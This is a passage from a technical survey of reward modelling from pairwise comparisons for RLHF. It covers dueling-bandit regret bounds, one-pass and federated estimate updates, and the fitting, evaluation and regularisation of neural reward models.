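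Both proofs assume that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, that the true reward function belongs to the class being fitted, and that rewards have a known bound. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use a fixed set of items, while Zhang and colleagues allow a new prompt in each round. For linear rewards, Di and colleagues had already removed κ from the leading term, according to Zhang and colleagues, who improve that term from dS^(3/2)√T to d√(ST). The main advance in both 2026 papers is to extend the results to rewards that aren't linear in known features. This generality requires more computation, because the algorithms must search over all plausible reward functions in every round. Zhang and colleagues suggest gradient-based approximations, but their guarantee doesn't cover these approximations.

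Ignoring constants and logarithms, GINOP's leading term exceeds the lower-order term κd³ only when T exceeds κ²d⁴. With ten features, that takes about 900,000 comparisons if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and about five trillion if they lie between −5 and 5. The theorem therefore shows that κ eventually stops mattering, but for widely spread rewards this happens only after far more comparisons than any realistic dataset contains. These are upper bounds on regret, so actual regret may be much lower, and neither paper shows that the κ terms are unavoidable.

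### Rewards and win probabilities

Some guarantees avoid κ by bounding the loss in win probability instead of the loss in reward. Suppose two answers have rewards 8 and 10 units above a weak reference answer, so they beat it 99.97% and 99.995% of the time. A learner that picks the worse one loses 2 units of reward each time, but only 0.03 percentage points of win probability. A bound on lost win probability can therefore be small even when the learner often makes this mistake. Converting it to a bound on lost reward requires dividing by the slope of the logistic function, which can multiply the bound by as much as κ.

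The same thing happens in logistic bandits with one item at a time. Let s be the slope of the logistic function at the best item's reward. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a bound with leading term d√(sT) for regret measured in probabilities, and note that measuring regret in rewards divides this term by s, giving d√(T/s). If the best item has a reward of 5, √s is about 0.08 and 1/√s is about 12, so saturation strengthens the guarantee about probabilities but weakens the one about rewards. In a dueling bandit, the ideal pair is the best item against itself, so the relevant slope is always 1/4.

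The problem also depends on the opponent. If we measure win probability against the best item instead of a weak reference, an item 10 units worse loses 0.49995 of win probability, so the reward loss is only 20 times the probability loss. Saha shows that this ratio lies between 2 and about 11 under the paper's bounds on rewards. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Chen and colleagues (2026) that uses this. It limits the loss of win probability against a fixed reference policy, then replaces the reference with a better one and repeats. As the reference improves, its answers come closer to the best ones, and the resulting guarantee about rewards no longer grows exponentially with their range.

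### GINOP in simulation

Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested GINOP on 30 items for 2,000 rounds and averaged the regret over 20 trials. In the linear experiments, each item had 10, 15 or 20 features, and θ* had length at most 2. GINOP had lower regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and FGTS.CDB, a method that picks items using random draws of plausible parameters. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that the other three methods depend on κ.

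The experiments support that explanation only weakly. Reward differences could be at most 4, so κ was at most about 57. It was probably smaller, because even if θ* had length 2, the largest gap among 30 random items of this kind would typically be about 2.6, which corresponds to a κ of about 15. CoLSTIM also had a handicap unrelated to its use of V. With the recommended settings, it spent its first 300 rounds on random pairs with 10 features, and its first 600 with 20. Comparing GINOP with a version that used V in place of H would have tested the explanation more directly.

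The simulations are too short to test the theorem. With ten features and κ = 57, the term κd³ is 57,000, but no algorithm could lose more than 8,000 in 2,000 rounds. The theoretical confidence sets are also too wide for practical use. For S = 2 and 2,000 rounds, the formula for β gives more than 4,800. The log-loss of θ = 0 after 2,000 comparisons is only 1,386, so the learner could never rule out that all features are irrelevant. A useful implementation needs a much smaller β, for which the proof gives no guarantee.

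Two further experiments used nonlinear rewards. On the Ackley function, a standard test function with many local peaks, GINOP clearly beat two methods and performed about as well as a third, MR-LPF. Like GINOP, MR-LPF has a guarantee without κ in the leading term, so this result fits the researchers' explanation better than the linear experiments do. With a cosine reward, GINOP had lower regret than two neural-network methods.

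### Choosing all the pairs in advance

These rules need the result of one comparison before they can choose the next, but developers of language models usually send labelers a large batch. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, therefore choose the whole batch before anyone labels it. They also try to minimize how far the answer chosen after training falls short of the best one, on the worst prompt. They ignore the rewards of the answers shown to labelers, because reading two bad answers doesn't harm a labeler.

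Under this objective, two excellent answers make a poor comparison if their features are nearly the same. The ODPO method selects pairs to compare so that the estimate is not very uncertain for any candidate pair. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that n comparisons can be divided among the candidate pairs so that zᵀV⁻¹z is at most about d/n for every pair, however many pairs there are. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimization routine, finds a nearly optimal division.

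The design has to use V because H depends on θ, which is unknown until the labels arrive. Using V instead of H does little harm if rewards are close together. Scheid and colleagues assume that the features and θ* have length at most 1, so reward differences are at most 2 and every slope is between 0.105 and 0.25. With ten features and 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the reward difference is then at most about 0.31 for every candidate pair. ODPO fits θ only once, after all the labels have arrived, whereas MaxInP, CoLSTIM and GINOP refit it to all the comparisons so far before choosing each pair.

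## How can the estimate be updated after each new comparison?

Refitting θ to the whole record before every new pair takes more computation as the record grows. After t comparisons, each gradient step has to read all t of them, and the solver needs on the order of log t steps to keep its own error below the statistical error. Over T rounds, the learner therefore reads on the order of T² log T comparisons, counting repeats. Even if each refit made only one pass over the record, 10,000 rounds would require about 50 million reads. The learner also has to store every comparison. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, describes this as a key bottleneck for reward models that keep learning.

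Starting each refit from the previous estimate reduces the number of passes, but each pass still reads every comparison collected so far. A learner could also refit only when the number of comparisons has doubled, which cuts the 50 million reads to about 16,000. But the learner would still have to store all the comparisons, and just before each refit its estimate would leave out almost half of them. One-pass methods instead use each comparison once, when it arrives, and then discard it.

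### Online gradient descent

The simplest one-pass method is the single-comparison gradient step behind Elo ratings, with a step size ηₜ that shrinks over time. Huang and colleagues use ηₜ = 1/(αt) for a constant α. If a step takes θ outside a fixed ball, their algorithm projects it onto the nearest point of the ball. Because individual estimates fluctuate, the algorithm uses the average of all estimates so far to choose pairs.

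With θ = 0 at the start and ηₜ = 1/t, the three comparisons (z = 1, 2, 3 and y = 1, 0, 1) give successive estimates of 0.5, −0.23 and 0.44. The running averages, including the starting point, are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.18. The learner stores only θ and the average.

This method's main weakness is that it ignores how precisely the earlier data determine each weight. Those data included 100 even comparisons between answers that differ by one example and four between answers that differ by a hundred words. Suppose the next pair differs in both ways, so z = (1, 1), the model predicts 50%, and the first answer wins. A gradient step raises both weights by the same amount, although the earlier data determine the weight on examples far more precisely. Steps of 1/(αt) work only if the comparisons keep supplying information in every direction, which Huang and colleagues assume.

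### Keeping the past as a quadratic

A log-loss looks like a quadratic near its minimum. According to Li and colleagues, Faury and colleagues used this in 2022 to replace the stored comparisons with a single matrix. If θₜ minimizes the loss on the earlier comparisons, the gradient of that loss is zero at θₜ, and the loss is roughly a constant plus ½(θ − θₜ)ᵀHₜ(θ − θₜ). The newest log-loss, ℓₜ, stays exact:

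θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes ℓₜ(θ) + (1/2η)(θ − θₜ)ᵀHₜ(θ − θₜ).

This is a form of online mirror descent, which tries to reduce the newest loss while penalizing movement away from the previous estimate. The penalty is large in directions that the data already determine well. The matrix starts at H₁ = λI, and after each update the learner adds σ′(zₜ·θₜ₊₁)zₜzₜᵀ to it.

Setting the gradient to zero gives

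θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(yₜ − σ(zₜ·θₜ₊₁))Hₜ⁻¹zₜ.

Analysts call the update implicit because the new estimate appears on both sides of its equation. For a first comparison with z = 1, y = 1 and η = λ = 1, the new estimate must satisfy θ = 1/(1 + e^θ), the same equation used earlier to show why the ridge estimate has no closed form. Li and colleagues point out that the update after comparison t therefore needs an inner solver, which takes on the order of log t steps, so the total time for T comparisons is on the order of T log T.

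In the linear model, that inner problem is easier than it sounds. Taking the inner product of both sides with zₜ leaves an equation for one number, u = zₜ·θₜ₊₁:

u = zₜ·θₜ + η(yₜ − σ(u)) zₜᵀHₜ⁻¹zₜ.

The left side rises with u and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution, and bisection finds it quickly. With hundreds of features, this search takes far less time than multiplying by the matrix. The shortcut fails only when the solution lies outside the allowed ball for θ.

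### A step with a formula

Li and colleagues remove the inner search by approximating the newest log-loss as well. Write p = σ(zₜ·θₜ) for the prediction before the outcome and g = (p − yₜ)zₜ for the gradient. Expanding the newest loss to second order around θₜ gives

ℓₜ(θ) ≈ ℓₜ(θₜ) + g·(θ − θₜ) + ½p(1 − p)[zₜ·(θ − θₜ)]².

Adding the quadratic that stands for the past and setting the gradient to zero gives

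g + p(1 − p)zₜzₜᵀ(θ − θₜ) + (1/η)Hₜ(θ − θₜ) = 0.

This is linear in θ. With H̃ₜ = Hₜ + ηp(1 − p)zₜzₜᵀ, the solution is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηH̃ₜ⁻¹g.

With η = 1, this is the Newton step for the whole record if θₜ fitted the past perfectly. When the result lies outside the ball of allowed parameters, the algorithm projects it back, measuring distance with H̃ₜ. The projection can again require a search for one number, but the amount of computation doesn't depend on t.

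Here are the steps for the three comparisons, with η = λ = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The theorems use different values.

| z | y | θ before | Prediction p | Gradient g | H̃ | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 1.250 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.690 | 1.380 | 2.096 | −0.258 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.258 | 0.315 | −2.054 | 4.120 | 0.240 |

Each of these steps has a formula, but the one-pass result only approximates the full ridge estimate, 0.227, which has no formula. The next table shows several ways to update the estimate after each comparison. The last column uses the same matrix Hₜ but leaves out the curvature of the newest loss.

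| Comparisons so far | Full ridge refit | Implicit update | Second-order update | First-order update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 2 | −0.224 | −0.226 | −0.258 | −0.684 |
| 3 | 0.227 | 0.231 | 0.240 | 0.729 |

The first-order update overshoots badly because it approximates the newest loss with a straight line. The second-order update avoids most of this error, and the implicit update gives nearly the same estimate as the refit.

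A one-pass estimate also depends on the order of the data. If the same comparisons arrive in reverse, the second-order update ends at 0.156 instead of 0.240, while the full refit gives 0.227 in both cases. Some error is unavoidable because no fixed set of totals can reproduce the maximum-likelihood estimate in general.

### Time and memory

Computing the inverse of H̃ₜ from scratch takes on the order of d³ operations. Because each comparison adds only one multiple of zₜzₜᵀ, the learner can instead store the inverse and correct it with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which takes on the order of d². The same formula gives a more readable version of the update:

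θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(yₜ − p)Hₜ⁻¹zₜ / (1 + ηp(1 − p)zₜᵀHₜ⁻¹zₜ).

Multiplying by Hₜ⁻¹ puts most of the change on the weights that the data determine least. In the case with 100 comparisons on examples and four on length, H has entries of 25 for examples and 1 for length. With η = 1, the win raises the weight on length by 0.397 and the weight on examples by 0.016.

These are the costs in the linear model, leaving out constants and projections:

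| Method | Numbers stored after t comparisons | Work for the next comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Refit by gradient descent | td | td per pass, with about log t passes |
| Online gradient descent | d | d |
| Implicit update | d² | d² and a search for one number |
| Second-order update | d² | d² |

Li and colleagues describe the complexity of their update as constant. It doesn't grow with the number of comparisons, t, but it does grow with the number of features, d. A full matrix for 4,096 features has about 16.8 million entries, as many numbers as 4,096 stored feature differences, so the update saves memory only when there are more than 4,096 comparisons. One pass over fewer than d comparisons also takes less computation than one update of the matrix, although a refit usually needs several passes.

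### How close a single pass stays to the truth

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the second-order estimate satisfies

‖θₜ − θ*‖_{Hₜ} ≤ a constant times √d (log(t/δ))²

in every round. This bound doesn't contain κ. They present this as an improvement by a factor of √κ on earlier bounds for maximum likelihood. But those bounds came from a loose analysis. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Bandits*, note that later work proved error bounds without κ for maximum likelihood too. The one-pass method's real advantage is that it gets a similar guarantee for less computation.

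Li and colleagues apply the estimate in three situations. If someone else chooses the comparisons, the learner selects answers by a pessimistic score, the estimated reward minus an error bar, and the loss depends on how well the data cover the best answers. If the learner chooses the most uncertain comparisons itself and then scores answers with the average of all its past estimates, the loss of the final policy is of order d√(κ/T). If the learner serves users while it learns, regret is of order d√(κT). GINOP, which refits every round, has no κ in its leading term, so the update that takes less computation has a weaker regret bound in this third situation. Li and colleagues measured κ at about 172 during their training runs, which would make √κ about 13.

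The settings in the proof are very cautious. If item features and θ have length at most 1 and there are ten features, the theorem uses η ≈ 2.35 and λ ≈ 3,070. A comparison with even odds and z of length 1 adds only 0.25 to H, so outweighing the penalty λ would take about 12,000 of them along one direction. The step size η exceeds 1 because the log-loss can curve less away from the current estimate than a quadratic predicts, and dividing the quadratic by η stops the learner from giving past comparisons too much weight.

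Zhang and colleagues improve the theory for bandits that show one option at a time and observe a reward such as a yes or no, a number or a count. For yes-or-no rewards, an earlier one-pass method by Faury and colleagues needed log t time per round and a warm-up phase. A 2023 one-pass method by Zhang and Sugiyama took constant time per round, but its regret bound had an extra factor of √(log T). The new algorithm, GLB-OMD, avoids these drawbacks, and its regret bound matches those of the best methods that refit, up to constants.

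Each updated estimate has already used the outcome it is scored on, so Zhang and colleagues' proof compares its log-loss with that of θ* through an intermediate forecaster. Before each outcome, the forecaster averages the predicted probabilities over a distribution of plausible parameters. Let M be the probability that the forecaster gave to all the outcomes so far, divided by their probability under θ*. M starts at 1, and each new outcome multiplies it by a factor with an expected value of exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, M has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. So with 95% probability, the total log-loss of θ* never exceeds the forecaster's by more than log 20, or about 3. The gap between the forecaster's log-loss and that of the one-pass estimates grows only in proportion to d log t, whatever the outcomes.

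This confidence set also applies to dueling bandits, but the regret bound doesn't carry over directly because it measures the loss from one option at a time.

The constants are again too large for practical use. With ten features and lengths of at most 1, the theorem sets λ = 280, and after 10,000 comparisons the 95% set has a radius of about 43 in the norm defined by H. If each comparison were a 50/50 choice, with z of length 1, and the comparisons covered all directions equally, H would be about 530 in each direction. The theorem would then guarantee an error of at most 43/√530, or about 1.9. But any two parameters of length at most 1 are within 2 of each other anyway, and the usual standard error would be about 0.06.

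### A test with language-model features

Li and colleagues tested the method on reward models built from two openly available language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each answer's features were the 4,096 numbers in the model's last layer. In the main efficiency test, each method could select 6,400 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the labelled winner the higher score.

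| Model and choice of comparisons | Maximum likelihood | Time | One-pass update | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, selected | 69.82 ± 0.4% | 4,982 s | 70.43 ± 0.3% | 1,489 s |
| Llama, random | 69.51 ± 0.5% | 4,876 s | 68.97 ± 0.6% | 1,456 s |
| Qwen, selected | 67.25 ± 0.4% | 4,701 s | 67.11 ± 0.5% | 1,325 s |
| Qwen, random | 67.36 ± 0.5% | 4,653 s | 66.80 ± 0.5% | 1,312 s |

The one-pass update is consistently faster, by a factor of about 3.4, but the accuracies are too close to rank the methods. The one-pass update is more accurate in only one of the four rows, by 0.61 points, and the uncertainty of that difference is about 0.5 points if the two errors are independent.

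The factor of 3.4 is also much smaller than expected from the theory. Training made 800 updates, each on a batch of eight comparisons. Refitting to all earlier data after each batch would require reading about 400 times as many comparisons as a single pass. Either other work, such as running the language model, took up most of the time, or the baseline did less than a full refit after every batch.

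The update in these experiments differs from the one in the theorem. Li and colleagues never store the matrix H. They use the curvature of the current batch, add a multiple of the identity that grows during training to replace the curvature from earlier batches, and solve the resulting equations approximately with three conjugate gradient steps. They also skip the projection. This reduces the work to order d but loses most of what H would have recorded about earlier comparisons. For a batch of one comparison, the update would be a rescaled gradient step along z, which would not reflect that earlier data had determined the weight on examples better than the weight on length. The results therefore support a fast approximate optimizer more than they support the algorithm with the guarantee.

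In a separate test on 30,000 randomly chosen comparisons, the new update reached a lower loss and higher accuracy than maximum likelihood fitted by stochastic gradient descent. The gap narrowed when both methods used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. Li and colleagues suggest that Adam already captures some of the same curvature information. When they updated every parameter of a smaller Llama model instead of only the last layer, the new method performed similarly to maximum likelihood. The theory doesn't cover that case, because the features change during training.

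The UltraFeedback comparisons come from GPT-4 rather than people. GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, and the version in these tests pairs the highest-scoring answer with a random one of the other three. The accuracies therefore measure agreement with GPT-4's scores, and the experiments provide little evidence of how well a one-pass learner would perform on inconsistent human choices.

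### Preferences that change

A one-pass learner becomes less responsive to new comparisons over time unless the method is changed. After 10,000 comparisons with z = 1 and predictions near 50%, H is about 2,500, and another win moves θ by only 0.0002 if η = 1. That is reasonable if people's preferences are stable, but if they have changed, the estimate will take thousands of comparisons to adjust.

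Lee and Oh (2026), in *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent*, let the memory fade. Before each update they replace Hₜ with

Aₜ = γHₜ + (1 − γ)λI,

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. They then take the second-order step with Aₜ in place of Hₜ. The contribution of old comparisons decays geometrically, while the ridge penalty keeps its full weight. With γ = 0.99, a comparison made 100 rounds ago has about 37% of its original weight, and the same stream of even comparisons brings H to a plateau of 25 + λ. For a small λ, a win then moves θ by about 0.02 however long the learner has been running. The estimate stays noisier as a result, so a smaller γ makes sense only if preferences change quickly.

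They measure regret against the best option under the current preferences. If θ* moves a total distance P over T rounds, the regret grows at most in proportion to P^(1/4)T^(3/4), ignoring other factors. This bound is useful only if P grows more slowly than T. If preferences change suddenly Γ times and stay fixed in between, the bound is of order Γ^(1/3)T^(2/3). A method that refits and restarts when it detects a change has a better bound, of order √(ΓT), but Lee and Oh note that its guarantee requires a fixed set of options and that no one has shown that it runs in polynomial time.

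Their learner chooses one option at a time, so the regret bounds don't directly apply to pairs of options. The analysis also assumes the path of θ* is fixed independently of the noise in the feedback, so it would not cover users whose tastes change because of how earlier choices happened to turn out.

### Sharing gradients between learners

One-pass updates also help when the data are spread over many devices. In the federated setting of Huang and colleagues, N learners have the same θ* but keep their comparisons private. Each learner picks pairs for its own user, while a central server maintains a common estimate. The total log-loss is a sum over learners, so the server needs only the sum of their gradients to compute the total gradient.

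The first algorithm, FLDB-GD, refits to all learners' data in each round. The server sends out θ, receives the gradients, takes a step and repeats until the fit converges. If every fit is exact, total regret is at most of order Nd + κd√(NT), so the average regret per learner is at most of order d + κd√(T/N). With 100 learners, the leading term per learner is a tenth of what it would be for a learner working alone. However, each round requires several exchanges of gradients.

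FLDB-OGD, the practical version, uses online gradient descent and communicates only every τ rounds:

1. Each learner adds up the gradients and the matrices zzᵀ from its newest comparisons.
2. After τ rounds, it sends both totals to the server.
3. The server adds the totals from all learners, takes one projected gradient step and averages the result with its past estimates.
4. The learners choose their next pairs with the averaged estimate, but compute new gradients at the latest one.

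With 1,000 rounds and 20 gradient steps per full fit, FLDB-GD needs 20,000 exchanges, whereas FLDB-OGD with τ = 10 needs 100. However, FLDB-OGD has a weaker regret bound. A larger τ reduces communication further but leaves the learners with an older estimate. In simulations in Huang and colleagues' preprint, FLDB-GD had lower regret than FLDB-OGD for the same number of learners, and both did better than a learner working alone.

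Sharing gradients only partly protects users' privacy. If τ = 1, a learner sends the gradient (p − y)z of a single comparison. Whichever item won, the negative of this vector points from the loser's features to the winner's, and the matrix zzᵀ gives the length of z. The server can therefore work out exactly how the preferred item's features differ from the other item's. A larger τ combines several comparisons, which makes this harder, but the algorithm as described adds no noise to hide them.

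### Moving towards the winner

The original algorithm of Yue and Joachims, dueling bandit gradient descent, doesn't estimate a reward at all. It keeps a vector w that determines how a search engine ranks its results, and improves w directly:

1. Pick a random direction v of length 1.
2. Compare the ranking from w with the ranking from w + δv.
3. If the new ranking wins, move w to w + γv, where γ is usually smaller than δ. Otherwise keep w.

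For example, if w = (−0.5, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and δ = 0.5, the challenger is (−0.2, 1.4). If it wins and γ = 0.1, w becomes (−0.44, 1.08). Both rankings are close to the current one, so once w is good, users never see a very bad ranking.

The method works because the challenger wins slightly more often when v points toward higher quality. If G is the gradient of the ranking's quality at w and δ is small, the logistic model gives the challenger about a ½ + (δ/4)v·G chance of winning. Averaged over all directions v, the ½ term cancels and the expected move is γδG/(4d), so the algorithm follows the gradient on average without computing it.

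That average is small compared with the random part of each move. With ten features and δ = 0.1, the expected move is 0.0025γG, but a winning challenger moves w by γ in a mostly random direction. Yue and Joachims proved that regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), under assumptions that include quality being a concave function of w. At 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, whereas √T is 100. The algorithm stores only d numbers and doesn't require the features of the results, but it doesn't update w when the challenger loses. It also doesn't score individual answers, which RLHF needs a reward model to do.

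## How are reward models for language models fitted to comparisons?

RLHF needs a score for every new response, which requires features that describe text. Developers take these features from an existing language model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token it computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and its output layer turns this vector into a probability for every possible next token. To build a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a single linear output. They feed in a prompt followed by a response and usually read the reward at the final token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The hidden state there can reflect all the text before it.

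If h is that hidden state, the reward is r = w·h + b, where w and b are the parameters of the new output. This is the standard form that Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, analyse. For two responses with hidden states h₁ and h₂,

r₁ − r₂ = w·(h₁ − h₂),

because b cancels. If developers freeze the language model and train only w, this is exactly the linear model, with θ = w and z = h₁ − h₂. The log-loss is convex, and the solvers, penalties and error bars for the linear case all apply.

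However, the number of features is large, since the one-pass experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose hidden state has 4,096 numbers. By Cover's result, a finite estimate would be unlikely with fewer than about 8,200 comparisons even if the choices were made by coin flip. If the features help predict the choices, more comparisons are needed.

The classical model, which fits a separate reward to each response, is not a workable alternative. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that developers often have only N/2 comparisons for N responses. The comparison graph then consists of disconnected pairs, so rewards can't be compared across pairs. By contrast, a public leaderboard they describe ranks 130 language models from 1.7 million comparisons and needs no features.

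### Training the whole network

In practice, developers usually train the language model's own weights along with w, so the features change during training. The loss keeps its form. If r⁺ is the reward of the chosen response and r⁻ that of the rejected one, each comparison adds

−log σ(Δ), where Δ = r⁺ − r⁻.

This loss is no longer convex as a function of the weights, as a network with two weights shows. The network multiplies a single input by a to get its feature, then multiplies the feature by w to get the reward. For one comparison in which the winner's input is larger by 1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−wa)). It is 0.018 at both w = a = 2 and w = a = −2, but 0.69 at their midpoint, w = a = 0. The gradient at the midpoint is zero, so gradient descent started there would stay there, although it isn't a minimum.

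The guarantees for fixed features therefore no longer hold. A solver may stop at different weights depending on its starting point, and an information matrix built from earlier comparisons describes features that the network no longer computes.

Sun and colleagues analyze a case in between, a small network trained on frozen features. They prove that its reward differences converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate, if training gets close to the lowest possible loss. But the rate depends heavily on the number of features, d. With fairly smooth rewards (β = 2 and α = 1 in their notation), the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), ignoring logarithms. For d = 2,048, halving the bound would take about 10¹⁵⁴ times as many comparisons. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of its accuracy on a real dataset.

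### Which comparisons change the network most

The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

−(1 − σ(Δ)) ∇(r⁺ − r⁻).

The size of a gradient step depends on the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome:

| Reward difference Δ | Predicted chance of the actual choice | Loss | Multiplier 1 − σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
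| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A comparison that the model gets wrong by three units has 20 times the multiplier of one that it gets right by three units. This helps the model correct its mistakes, but it also gives mislabeled comparisons a large influence.

For the weights w, the other factor, ∇(r⁺ − r⁻), is h⁺ − h⁻, so responses with similar hidden states produce small updates. Xie and colleagues give the example of two almost identical programs, one of which contains a fatal error. The model learns much less from this pair than from one in which one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, even if it is equally wrong about both pairs, because the hidden states of the refusal and the compliant response are far apart. On RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the reasoning category had both the closest hidden states and the smallest gradients.

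The proposed remedy, NormBT, divides each comparison's loss by the distance between the two hidden states, relative to a running average. With 80,000 training comparisons and models of two to three billion parameters, it improved accuracy on the reasoning category by more than 5% in some settings. This reweighting would be a mistake in the linear model with fixed features, because a large z carries more information about θ, and maximum likelihood already weights comparisons in the most precise way if the model is right. The gains therefore probably come from something the linear theory leaves out, such as features that don't yet separate good code from bad.

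### From comparisons to a trained language model

A typical training run has these steps:

1. Sample two or more responses to each prompt, and ask people or another language model which is better.
2. Set aside some prompts, with all their comparisons, for testing.
3. Attach a new linear output to a trained language model.
4. Take a minibatch of comparisons, score both responses in each with the same network, and update the weights with the average gradient.
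5. Stop after one or a few passes, and keep the version with the highest accuracy on the held-out comparisons.
6. Freeze the reward model and use its scores to train the language model that will answer users.

Christiano and colleagues used this approach in 2017 to train agents by reinforcement learning. According to *RENEW* (2026), people compared short segments of an agent's behaviour, and a label of 0.5 meant that two segments were equally good. The InstructGPT team applied the approach to a general-purpose language model in 2022. Its labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same prompt are correlated, and shuffling them led to overfitting, so the team used all the comparisons from a prompt in a single update.

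The same problem appears in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which fits reward models to people's ratings of scientific hypotheses. When the researchers trained on all ten comparisons from each ranking of five hypotheses, accuracy reached nearly 90% on the training data but stayed below 60% on test data. They then kept only the four comparisons between neighbours in each ranking. Their best model, with 14 billion parameters, reached about 61%.

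Recent datasets differ greatly in size. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses 82,000 comparisons. Some come from human annotators, and others were built by pairing a good answer from a weaker model with a bad one from a stronger model. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses 70,000. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and trained on 26 million of them, mostly labelled by language models.

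| Network | Comparisons | Comparisons per update | Updates in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 82,000 | 256 | 320 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion | 70,000 | 256 | 273 |
| Llama 3 and Qwen3, 0.6 to 8 billion | 26 million | 10,240 | 2,539 |

More data helps only if the labels are good. In an earlier version of the Skywork dataset, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons didn't improve on the initial model. A model trained on 290,000 curated comparisons beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times larger. In a smaller test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points and filtering by people added 2.3. Annotators did much better when they could use search engines and run code than when they saw only the conversation and the two responses.

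### What the accuracy figures mean

The 72-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron-Cascade* scores 95.2% on RewardBench, and a 7-billion-parameter version scores 92.0%. The best-curated 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 96.4% on RewardBench but 77.3% on a test made of real people's preferences. People's choices between two ordinary answers are harder to predict than RewardBench comparisons, many of which have a clearly better answer.

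*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them new. For most prompts, the model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The Skywork model scores 84.1%. These accuracy figures don't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right, since a model that predicts 51% for every correct choice has perfect accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends also checking calibration and the effect on the final language model.

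To test that effect, Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N sampling. Across 113 reward models, the quality of these responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. Here differences in benchmark score mattered only among the low-scoring reward models, and reward models built on a different base model from the one being trained did much worse than their scores suggested.

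In *Nemotron-Cascade*'s version of this training, the language model writes eight responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores each. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, then makes responses with positive results more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the average removes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. Because the scores have no natural zero or lower limit, the pipeline penalizes a response that mixes languages by giving it a reward 10 below the lowest in the batch.

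After about 800 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on ArenaHard, a test of general answer quality, rose from 71.7 to 89.9. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow exact instructions, fell from 66.3 to 45.5. The researchers think the drop is partly because the qualities people prefer can conflict with strict constraints. Prompts unlike those in the comparison data also made training unstable, so the researchers reused prompts from that data.

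Optimisation can also amplify a habit of the people who made the comparisons. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies explanations meant to help people judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. It fits five small networks to 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 people and uses the networks' average score as the reward. After training with this reward, the model's explanations often pointed to signs of a human author even when an AI had written the text.

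### Regularisation in a neural reward model

A network with billions of weights can fit almost any set of choices, and it can then lower the loss further by increasing all the reward differences. The most common protection is to stop training early. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, one pass over the data worked better than longer training. Malik and colleagues found that one pass isn't always best, since eight of their 18 best models had trained for two.

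Many runs also use AdamW, an optimizer with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This resembles a ridge penalty, but it has very little effect in short runs. With a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁶, 320 updates and a common decay setting of 0.01, the total shrinkage is about 0.0006%. Taking few, small steps limits the weights far more than the decay does.

Other methods change the loss:

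- Label smoothing treats each choice as, say, 0.9 of a win and 0.1 of a loss. The loss for that comparison then has a finite minimum, at Δ = log 9, or about 2.2. Adding fictitious results to a Bradley–Terry fit works in the same way.
- A margin m replaces σ(Δ) with σ(Δ − m), where m is larger for stronger preferences. With m = 1, a comparison with Δ = 2 has a multiplier of 0.27 instead of 0.12, so training continues to widen the gap. The price is that σ(Δ) is no longer the model's estimate of how often people would choose the response.
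- A centring penalty adds a multiple of (r⁺ + r⁻)², which keeps rewards near zero without directly limiting their difference. It sets the average reward of each pair near zero even if both responses are terrible, so a positive reward still doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable.
- A language-model penalty keeps the original output layer and continues to train it on text, using the same hidden states. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) introduced this to stop the features from becoming too specialised to the training comparisons.

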